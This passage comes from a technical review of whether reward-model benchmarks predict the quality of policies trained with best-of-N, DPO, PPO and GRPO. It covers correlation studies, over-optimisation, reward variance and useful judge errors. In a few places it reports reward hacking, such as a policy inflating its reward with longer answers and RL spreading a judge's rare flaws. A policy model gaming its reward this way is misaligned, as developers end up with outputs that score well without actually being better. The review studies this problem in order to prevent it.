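| Huo and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
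| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.37 |

"SFT" marks a model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The last two rows are rank correlations, and the 0.72 is calculated from the published scores of the 17 judges.

These figures are hard to compare, partly because including a few very bad judges raises a correlation, as it did between benchmarks. This makes a high correlation less useful to a developer, who usually wants to choose between several good judges.

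### Nine judges and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues were the only one of the four teams to rely mainly on people to grade the trained policies. They picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. The starting policy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and one from a random place in that model's ranking became the rejected answer. The team then used DPO to train a separate policy on each reward model's pairs, which gave nine policies that differed only in which reward model had labelled their training data.

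For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. A Bradley-Terry model turned the votes into scores:

| Judge used for training | Arena score | 95% interval | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 |
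| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 |

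Four of the nine trained policies scored below the starting policy. Their intervals overlap heavily with the starting policy's, so there is no good evidence that training made them worse, but voters didn't notice an improvement either. The best and worst trained policies are only 44 points apart, which on the usual Arena scale means the best would win about 56% of votes between them, leaving out ties.

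A judge's accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. For average accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs, the correlation was about 0.6 on the published figures. How well a judge ranked the 20 models in the vote data had almost no predictive value. For instance, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked those models much as the voters did despite its low accuracy on single votes, and it trained one of the weakest policies. InternLM2-7B-Reward had the opposite profile and trained the third-best policy. This makes sense because DPO learns from individual pairs, so errors that average out in a ranking of models still end up in the training data.

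RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores, but Frick and colleagues had chosen judges that already did well on RewardBench. Small differences among top judges may reflect noise or tuning to the benchmark, so the result doesn't mean that higher RewardBench scores predict lower Arena scores for judges in general. It is still a problem for anyone who uses RewardBench to choose among the top judges, as developers tend to do.

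The design gave PPE an advantage over RewardBench. Chatbot Arena supplied PPE's vote labels, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and the final grades, so PPE was only predicting more votes from the same website. With only nine judges, the correlation of 0.77 is also imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared seven measures on seven groups of prompts before singling out the one that worked best. Both the 0.77 and the 0.80 they reached with low quantiles would probably be lower with nine new judges.

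Voters may have preferred answers because they were longer and more heavily formatted. Frick and colleagues checked this by adding length and Markdown to the Bradley-Terry model, to separate their effects from the rest of each policy's score. The order of the policies barely changed, and the best policy's lead over the starting policy shrank from 38 points to 32. The correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with correctness scores didn't change. Length and formatting therefore explain only a small part of the result, although the check doesn't cover other aspects of style, such as a confident tone.

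### The same judges in best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results in both selection and training. In the selection test, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering maths, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. They used each of 113 reward models to select the answers it scored highest, and the average quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. Factuality was the most predictive of the benchmark's six domains. The maths domain predicted results in maths and coding well, while Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

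The 0.87 correlation applies to a policy that makes many mistakes. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger models as generators, but too many of the models' 16 answers per prompt were right, so the choice of judge made little difference. The judges' results on different tests also stopped correlating with each other. A developer who wants to select answers from a strong policy would need harder prompts to see the same effect.

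For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. The table gives the range of scores for four groups of judges:

| Judges | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on a Tulu model, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
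| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

In the first group, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the trained policies differ by only 1.2. The correlation between the two is about −0.26, which is probably noise. Two of the nine judges have the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, yet their policies still differ by 0.8 points. Above a benchmark score of about 50, then, a higher score did not lead to a measurably better policy. These policies did about as well as one trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data, which scored 60.3.

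Some of this levelling off may come from how Malik and colleagues reported the results. For each judge, they tried several training settings and kept the best intermediate version of the policy. If training with a weak judge eventually made the policy worse, the version they kept could come from before the decline. Developers can do the same when they have reliable tests of the final policy, but for objectives such as tone or tact they often have little besides the judge to test it with.

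The benchmark did identify the judges that made policies much worse. Training with the judge that scored 6.1 on the benchmark produced a policy whose best score was 38.0, 16 points below the starting policy.

### Matching the judge to the policy

Of the 17 judges, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. The cleanest comparison is between judges trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. The one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.0 on RewardBench 2, and the policy trained with it scored 60.4. Two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.6 and 72.1, and their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. Changing the judge's base model therefore raised the RewardBench 2 score by over 4 points and lowered the policy's score by about 5.

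Without the three deliberately bad judges, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results changes from 0.72 to −0.72. Among the 14 judges that a developer might actually consider, those with higher scores therefore tended to produce worse models after PPO. For the same 14 judges, the benchmark's correlation with best-of-16 results is still about 0.65. Other benchmarks also correlate negatively with the PPO results for these judges, from about −0.3 for PPE's human votes to −0.8 for the original RewardBench.

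The mismatched models were more closely related than the phrase "different base models" suggests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Two judges built on Tulu 3 8B RL, a related model with more training than the policy, worked as well as those built on the policy itself. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

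The results don't establish why PPO training went wrong with the Llama judges. Reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model, so a Llama judge might undervalue Tulu's answers in general. But the best-of-16 answers also came from Tulu, and the Llama judges chose between them better than any others did, so the problem must have emerged as PPO changed the policy.

The evidence for matching a judge's training prompts to those used in PPO is weaker. Two judges built on Tulu 3 8B SFT were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from the PPO prompts. Their policies scored 1 to 4 points below those in the first group, but the judges also did worse than most of that group in best-of-16, which involves no training. The Skywork data mainly raised their scores on Focus and Safety, which the best-of-16 tests hardly measure. Their RewardBench 2 scores may therefore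 overstate how well they judge these tasks, regardless of any mismatch in prompts.

These results come from one policy and five mismatched judges, so they don't show that a mismatch always hurts. Huo and colleagues trained a policy made from Llama 3.1 8B with judges built on Llama Instruct models, which is a similar mismatch. After PPO with one of these judges, the policy still beat its starting version in 57% of comparisons. The study didn't include a matched judge, which might have improved the policy more.

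### Judges that differ mainly in their training data

Huo and colleagues trained the ten judges themselves, training two Llama models (3 billion and 8 billion parameters) separately on 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 preference pairs from the same collection. They then used each judge to train one policy with PPO. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's, one objective at a time, using XSTest prompts for harmlessness and AlpacaEval prompts for the other objectives.

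For every objective, the judge's accuracy on the hard version of MRMBench had a correlation above 0.8 with the policy's win rate on that objective. This is the only one of the four experiments to score each objective separately, so it may be the most useful for multi-objective training.

The judges differ mainly in size and amount of training data. More data probably makes a judge better at everything, which would raise both its benchmark scores and its policy's win rates. A judge's coherence score might then predict its policy's harmlessness just as well as the judge's harmlessness score does. Ruling this out would require showing that each score predicts its own objective better than the other scores do, preferably with judges that are strong on different objectives. A developer choosing between a judge that is good on safety and one that is good on correctness needs that kind of evidence.

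More data doesn't seem to fully explain MRMBench's correlation, because it should have raised the other benchmarks' correlations in the same way. For overall win rates, the correlation was 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. With only ten judges, MRMBench's lead over RM-Bench could easily be due to chance. Its lead over RewardBench is more suggestive of a real difference, but is also uncertain.

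Reward model size had a similar effect in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's paper on training a family of reasoning models. The team trained reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same RLHF recipe. The policy trained with the largest reward model did best on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, even when scores were adjusted for style. It was also about 3% more accurate on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, than the policy trained with the smallest, while coding results differed by less than 1%.

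A higher RewardBench score didn't always mean a better ArenaHard score. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest judge. The team concluded that a judge's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score.

### Six judges for personal preferences

Ma and colleagues tested whether Personalized RewardBench predicts how well a policy serves individual users. They paired a very small policy (0.5 billion parameters) with six reward models, three from Skywork and three from InternLM2. A larger Qwen model graded the policy's answers from 0 to 1 against each user's rubric.

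| Judge | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Without any judge, the policy averaged 0.136. The benchmark ranked the best judge first, but the judge it ranked last, with accuracy not far above chance, came second in both tests. The rank correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six judges, a rank correlation must be about 0.89 or higher to be unlikely to arise by chance.

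Ma and colleagues emphasise a different measure, NDCG, on which the benchmark scores 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1. NDCG gives most of the weight to the top of the ranking, so under their formula a benchmark that ranked the best of six judges first and the other five in reverse order would still score 0.90. The high scores therefore mostly reflect ranking the best judge first, which a random ranking would do one time in six. They do show that their benchmark predicts these results better than two older personalised test sets, whose rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

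They also report narrow confidence intervals for each judge's benchmark accuracy as evidence that the rankings are robust. Those intervals show that about a thousand test items per subject area are enough to measure one judge's accuracy, but six judges are still a small sample for testing whether the ranking predicts the trained model.

The PPO results also look unstable. Two of the six policies ended up worse than the starting policy. The policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.02 on questions about society. Ma and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which probably made such collapses more likely. A developer who keeps the penalty might get a different ranking.

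### How close the benchmark is to the task

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in how closely each benchmark resembles the policy's task. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tests this fairly directly by measuring the same judges' ranking accuracy on two sets of prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much the policies improved through reinforcement learning, while accuracy on the training prompts predicted that improvement substantially better.

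Cultural knowledge gives a similar contrast. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO on multilingual prompts. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results. Scores on CARE, the paper's own test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.77. A benchmark can therefore still predict a policy's results after reinforcement learning, although the comparison favours CARE if its items resemble the tasks used to grade the policies.

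*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how the similarity between benchmark items and downstream tasks affects prediction for judges that handle text, audio and images. The benchmark's correlation with downstream performance was 0.94 on tasks similar to its own items (88% of variation explained) and 0.72 on other tasks (52%). The first figure alone would therefore overstate how well the benchmark predicts performance on a new kind of task.

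Narrow benchmarks can also predict well because the task is narrow. *ToolRM* (2025) introduces a benchmark for judges of tool calls, in which a model must call software with the right inputs. Across 11 judges and six generators, benchmark scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with accuracy under best-of-32 selection on five test sets. The average for a single generator ranged from 0.62 to 0.94, so how well the benchmark predicted accuracy depended a good deal on which model produced the answers, even for one well-defined task and a fixed method.

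Alternatively, the benchmark may have suitable prompts but measure the wrong thing. *R-Align* (2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 set, nearly all of them chose the right answer 73% to 76% of the time, and this accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained with them. A score that also required sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.95.

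That is a large improvement, and it makes sense that a judge that reaches a correct verdict for bad reasons would fail on other answers. But the accuracies fell in a narrow range, which would have tended to lower the simpler measure's correlation. The comparison also includes the paper's own judges, which had been trained to reason well. If that training improved them in other ways, some of the reasoning score's higher correlation would be due to those improvements.

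### Why best-of-N agrees with benchmarks more than reinforcement learning does

In best-of-N, a judge does almost exactly what a benchmark tests. It has to rank a good answer first among a few from a fixed policy. A RewardBench 2 item is best-of-4 with known labels, except that its answers usually come from several models. A judge that can pick the right answer out of four can probably do so out of 16.

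Selection also limits how much harm a rare error can do. Suppose the policy would write a certain worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the judge gives it the highest possible score. Best-of-16 can return that answer only if it is among the 16 samples, which happens for at most 16 prompts in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because once the policy happens to write the answer, the high reward makes it more likely to write it and be rewarded again. After enough updates, it could become the policy's usual answer.

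Ma and colleagues' results fit this account. Best-of-16 sampling improved on the starting policy with all six judges, giving results between 0.18 and 0.23. PPO with the same judges gave results between 0.08 and 0.33.

Best-of-N can only shift the distribution of answers towards those the policy already gives fairly often, whereas PPO can build up a habit that the starting policy almost never shows. A benchmark made from ordinary answers is unlikely to include examples of that habit. The difference isn't simply that PPO changes the answers more. PPE uses 32 answers per prompt partly because picking the best of 32 shifts the distribution about as far as PPO does, by a standard measure of distance.

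Training also depends on things that ranking accuracy doesn't measure, including how widely a judge's scores vary and which kinds of errors it makes. The learning rate, the random seed and the choice of when to stop add noise too. Two of the Llama judges in the experiment by Malik and colleagues had identical listed settings, yet their policies differed by 1.3 points, more than the full range among the nine matched judges. Best-of-N avoids most of this noise because it involves no training run. It also takes little enough compute to try with 113 judges instead of 17, which makes the estimate of the correlation more precise.

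DPO, as Frick and colleagues use it, falls between the two. The judge ranks only answers from the starting policy, but training still changes the policy's behaviour on every prompt. Their 0.77 may therefore be too high for PPO or GRPO, even with judges similar to theirs.

Not every result follows the pattern. Ma and colleagues found a higher rank correlation with PPO than with best-of-16, but the whole difference comes from two Skywork judges swapping ranks. The high PPO correlation for MRMBench is harder to dismiss, although nobody tested those ten judges in best-of-N, and they were far more alike than the judges on a public leaderboard.

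### When another model grades the policy

Huo et al. and Ma et al. used language models to grade their policies. This weakens the evidence only if the grader's mistakes are systematic. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts, and the rest tend to lower the correlation between benchmark scores and policy grades. A benchmark that still predicts a noisy grader's results would probably predict a perfect grader's results at least as well.

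The main problem is that the grader and the judges can share a bias. Suppose the grader and the judges that rank highest on the benchmark all give higher scores to long answers. Policies trained with those judges will write long answers, and the grader will score these policies higher. The benchmark will then appear to predict quality when it is predicting length. Adjusting for length can change the order of the judges, as it did when Shinoda and colleagues adjusted the results of their corrected reward models.

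Huo and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and discarded comparisons where its verdict changed. They also had people judge in place of GPT-4 on 200 AlpacaEval prompts, and the correlations remained strong. But the human check covered only coherence, complexity and verbosity. The results for helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness, which matter more to most developers, still depend on GPT-4. Correctness is the most worrying of these, because a grader that mistakes a false claim for a true one will reward a policy for repeating it.

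The check by Ma and colleagues is weaker than it looks. Their grader preferred the same answer as human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs, but those pairs are easy to tell apart with the rubric in view, so nearly any competent grader would agree with people about them. Grading is harder in the downstream test, where the answers come from tiny policies, some of which PPO had pushed into strange behaviour. The grader was also much more lenient than people towards rejected answers, giving them an average of 0.39 where people gave 0.12. This matters because most of the policies score below 0.2, so a small amount of undeserved credit could change their order.

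Automatic checks have gaps too. The seven tests that Malik and colleagues used for best-of-16 don't include one for harmlessness, so the 0.87 doesn't show whether a judge would keep a policy safe. None of the four experiments tested whether a judge's decisions on conflict pairs predict how the policy it trains balances objectives, which a developer who has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness would need to know. Huo and colleagues came closest, but they graded each objective separately, and their judges probably improved on all the objectives together.

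## Why an accurate judge can train a worse policy

In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, the judges with the highest RewardBench 2 scores barely improved the policy. The particular models they used may partly explain this, but ranking accuracy also leaves out things that matter in training. It counts every misranked pair equally and doesn't measure how far apart the scores are or which answers the policy is likely to write.

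### Over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

Over-optimisation means raising a judge's score past the point where the answers stop improving. Measuring it requires the true quality of every answer, which nobody has for human preferences. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) therefore built a synthetic test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as judges, which gave 90 combinations. They then used the judges to optimise a Llama policy with best-of-N and with PPO, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

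They measured success as a share of the possible gain:

share = (true gain when optimising the judge) / (true gain when optimising the truth)

A share of 1 means that using an imperfect judge lost no true reward. Wen and colleagues use this share to estimate regret, the true reward a developer loses by optimising the judge's score instead.

Across the combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate these correlations. But their judges differed only in label noise, which made policy quality easier to predict from accuracy, and judges with similar accuracy still trained policies of quite different quality.

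Their explanation starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Its mildest form is regressional Goodhart. Suppose a judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error. The answer with the highest score is probably good, but its error is probably also positive, which makes its true quality lower than its score. For the same reason, the top student in an exam usually does a little worse on a retake.

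If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is:

real share = (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the judge's errors have the same variance as the answers' true quality, half of the apparent gain is real. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge picks the best of 16 answers, the winner's score is about 2.5 points above average, but its quality is only 1.25 above. A perfect judge would pick an answer 1.77 above average.

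Wen and colleagues plot how the real share depends on ranking accuracy. They solve the equations numerically, although the relationship simplifies to:

real share = cos²(180° × (1 − accuracy))

An accuracy of 90% gives a real share of about 90%, while 75% gives 50% and 60% gives only 10%.

In the regressional Goodhart model, two judges with the same accuracy are equally useful, and selecting more strongly for high scores never makes the answers worse. The model can explain why selection improves answers less when the judge is inaccurate, but not why equally accurate judges train different policies. That difference requires errors that violate the model's assumptions, for instance by clustering among the answers the judge scores highest.

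Two judges with the same pairwise accuracy can select very different answers. Suppose each ranks the same ten answers, which form 45 pairs. The first judge reverses the order within the top three answers, within the next three, and within the three after that, but correctly ranks the worst answer last. The second judge puts the worst answer first and ranks the other nine correctly. Each judge gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 80%, but in best-of-10 the first returns the third-best answer and the second returns the worst.

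Wen and colleagues found that, as selection became stronger, true quality hardly fell when the ground truth was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, but eventually declined for nearly every judge when the ground truth was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped. They don't establish why the choice of ground truth made such a difference.

The choice of answer pairs in a benchmark also affected how well it predicted the results. The most predictive test sets paired middling answers with poor ones for best-of-N, and very good answers with middling ones for PPO. This makes sense because PPO changes the policy more, so the judge compares better answers than the starting policy would usually give. A benchmark that pairs good answers with obvious failures would not test the distinctions that matter late in training.

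Their results by category are discouraging for anyone choosing a judge objective by objective. With PPO, a judge's accuracy on chat prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the policy's chat results, while its accuracy on safety prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with those same results. The correlation between maths accuracy and maths results was 0.15. For code and safety, however, accuracy in the same category predicted results better than accuracy in other categories. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO because every update changes the same model.

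### Judges that barely separate the policy's answers

Over-optimisation concerns training that goes too far. Training can also go too slowly, even if the judge ranks every pair correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how widely a judge's scores vary over the answers a policy would give to a prompt:

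reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

Both averages weight each answer by how likely the policy is to write it, so the same judge can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each 25% of the time:

| Answer | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
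| Third | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

Judge A ranks all six pairs correctly, and Judge B ranks only three. Both give an average score of 0.5, but Judge B's reward variance is 0.035, 70 times Judge A's 0.0005.

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable parameter, and a training step changes that parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. The best answer scores 0.03 above average under Judge A and 0.3 above average under Judge B, so training with Judge B raises its parameter ten times as fast. Training with Judge B also wrongly lowers the second answer's parameter, but average true quality still starts rising four times as fast as it does with Judge A.

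Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training for any language model that chooses words in the usual way. The minimum time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times lower makes that minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to increases in true quality as well as in the judge's score. Training is slow because, when the variance is low, the gradient (the direction and size of the training update) is small and can't grow quickly.

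Two further theorems apply to the simple policies with one parameter per answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate judge that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate judge that trains it quickly. The slow judge gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce, while the fast one gives a high score to a single good answer and low scores to the rest, in almost any order. Razin and colleagues also construct two judges that each work well for a different group of policies, so no single ranking of judges can be right for every policy.

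Best-of-N doesn't have this problem. A perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice there, since only the order of the scores matters.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model Pythia-2.8B and treated ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. They trained five judges on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made an artificial judge by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserved the ranking of answers to each prompt but shrank the differences between their scores. All the judges' scores were on the same overall scale.

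| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
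| ArmoRM, the truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers sampled for the same prompt, but doesn't divide the difference by the rewards' standard deviation. True quality rose much more slowly with the compressed judge than with less accurate judges. During roughly the first pass through the training prompts, training with an imperfect judge even beat training with true quality as the reward.

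Across the six judges other than the ground truth, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after half a pass through the training data. Accuracy had a negative correlation with that gain, −0.28 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 on the UltraFeedback answers. Much of this is due to the artificial judge, which had perfect accuracy but the lowest variance. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

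Variance alone predicted true quality less well in the other experiments. In three versions with a smaller Pythia policy, its correlation with true quality was only 0.26 to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 and 0.73 in two of them, but only 0.29 in the third, where the judges' variances were mostly similar. High variance mainly shows that a judge will change the policy quickly, and the judge must also be accurate for the change to be an improvement. Among public reward models, for example, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies tested with RLOO, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it never produced the best policy.

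The advantage of high variance can also be temporary. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect judges, and sometimes fell. A less accurate judge that separates answers well might therefore be a reasonable choice for a short training run, but there is more reason to value accuracy in a long one.

### Whether GRPO removes the variance problem

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation ought to cancel the effect of compressed scores. In the example with four answers, it also makes Judge A, previously the worse judge for training, the better one. The best answer now gets a credit of 1.34 from Judge A and 1.60 from Judge B, and average true quality starts rising about twice as fast with Judge A as with Judge B.

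There is a minor practical limit because GRPO adds a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, as the formula in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows. If a judge's scores differ by much less than this constant, the credits stay close to zero and the signal remains weak.

Noise is a bigger obstacle. Suppose four answers are equally good, but irrelevant wording makes the judge's scores differ by a few thousandths. The division turns these differences into credits as large as those for a real difference in quality. Razin and colleagues raise this concern about a similar fix, multiplying all of a judge's scores by a constant. When the true gradient is tiny, noise can dominate the estimate, and scaling amplifies the noise too. In preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards did not change the trends they had found.

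The study includes GRPO runs with four public reward models and three policies, but none with the compressed judge, which would have been the most direct test. With one Llama policy, RM-Tulu-V2-8B, the best judge under RLOO, had the lowest average result under GRPO, although all four GRPO results were within the variation between runs. The listed settings sample only two answers per prompt. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the winner +1 and the loser −1 regardless of the gap between their scores, so the training signal reflects only which answer won.

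*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Removing the division improved win rates on two chat benchmarks and made answers more varied when rewards came from a Bradley-Terry model, but it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

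By contrast, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats the division as a way to set the step size for each prompt, with larger steps where the training objective is smoother. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this makes training faster than a basic method without the division.

Removing the division can also hurt training when there are several objectives. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Models trained with ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, while those trained without the division did so 0% of the time, with nearly the same accuracy on the task. Dr. GRPO is GRPO with the division removed (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026), so it and similar variants are not a safe default for multi-objective training.

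GRPO probably removes most of the variance problem when a judge's small score differences are meaningful, but when they are mostly noise, it makes training noisy instead of slow.

### How a wrong score can speed up training

A judge's mistakes can also help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, shows how, using a policy with five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. In one setting, the policy initially gives the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%.

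Training with the true rewards goes as follows:

1. The average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1 = 0. Both the best and the mediocre answer are above average, so training favours both.
2. The push on each answer is its probability times its lead over the average. That gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one, which therefore gains eight times as much.
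3. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the mediocre answer's rapid growth makes the best answer less likely at first.
4. Once the bad answers have almost disappeared, the average is close to 0.8. If the policy gives the mediocre answer 98% of the time and the best one 2%, the average is 0.804 and the push on the best answer is 0.02 × 0.196, or about 0.004. Training almost stalls.

Now suppose the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The starting average falls to −0.9, and only the best answer scores above it. The push on the best answer is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the push on the mediocre one is 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05, so the policy moves straight to the best answer.

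The true rewards start with a variance of 0.82 and the mistaken ones with only 0.19, so low starting variance can't explain the stall. A developer who chose the rewards with the higher starting variance would pick the slower option. The variance collapses later, when the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time.

Shang and colleagues prove that training can take arbitrarily longer with the true rewards than with the mistaken ones if the best answer is rare enough at the start. However, the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly. If p is the best answer's starting probability, their lower bound on the time with the true rewards grows like p^(−14/13), and their upper bound on the time with the mistaken rewards grows like p^(−1). Making the best answer a million times rarer therefore raises the guaranteed ratio by a factor of only about three, though the actual ratio may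 be larger.

The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple policy that gives each answer a fixed list of features, and exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers, though the stall also occurred in small experiments with sampled gradients. The main theorem also assumes that the answers share no features. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it can help the policy reach the best answer, so giving it a low score could do harm. If learning the mediocre answer works against learning the best one, the policy may never reach the best answer.

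### Which errors do harm

The same analysis lets Shang and colleagues sort a judge's errors by their effect on training:

| Effect | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores above the best one | The policy learns the bad answer |
| Harmful | A common bad answer gets a middling score | The policy can stall on it |
| Usually harmless | A wrong score is still below the policy's average | Training pushes the answer down anyway |
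| Usually harmless | A wrong score goes to an answer the policy hardly ever writes | The answer has little influence on the update |
| Helpful | A common mediocre answer gets a low score | The policy doesn't stall on it |

A wrong score below the average does do harm if it goes to the best answer, because training then pushes that answer down.

The result on rare answers holds only for a fixed amount of training. The starting probability that counts as safe shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a rare error that is harmless in a short run can become serious in a longer one. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier point that reinforcement learning can make a one-in-a-million flaw common.

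Partial credit is a practical case of the stall. It matters for multi-objective training because a sum of separate scores gives an answer credit even if it meets only one objective. Shang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each added two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 points for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 point only if the answer met both.

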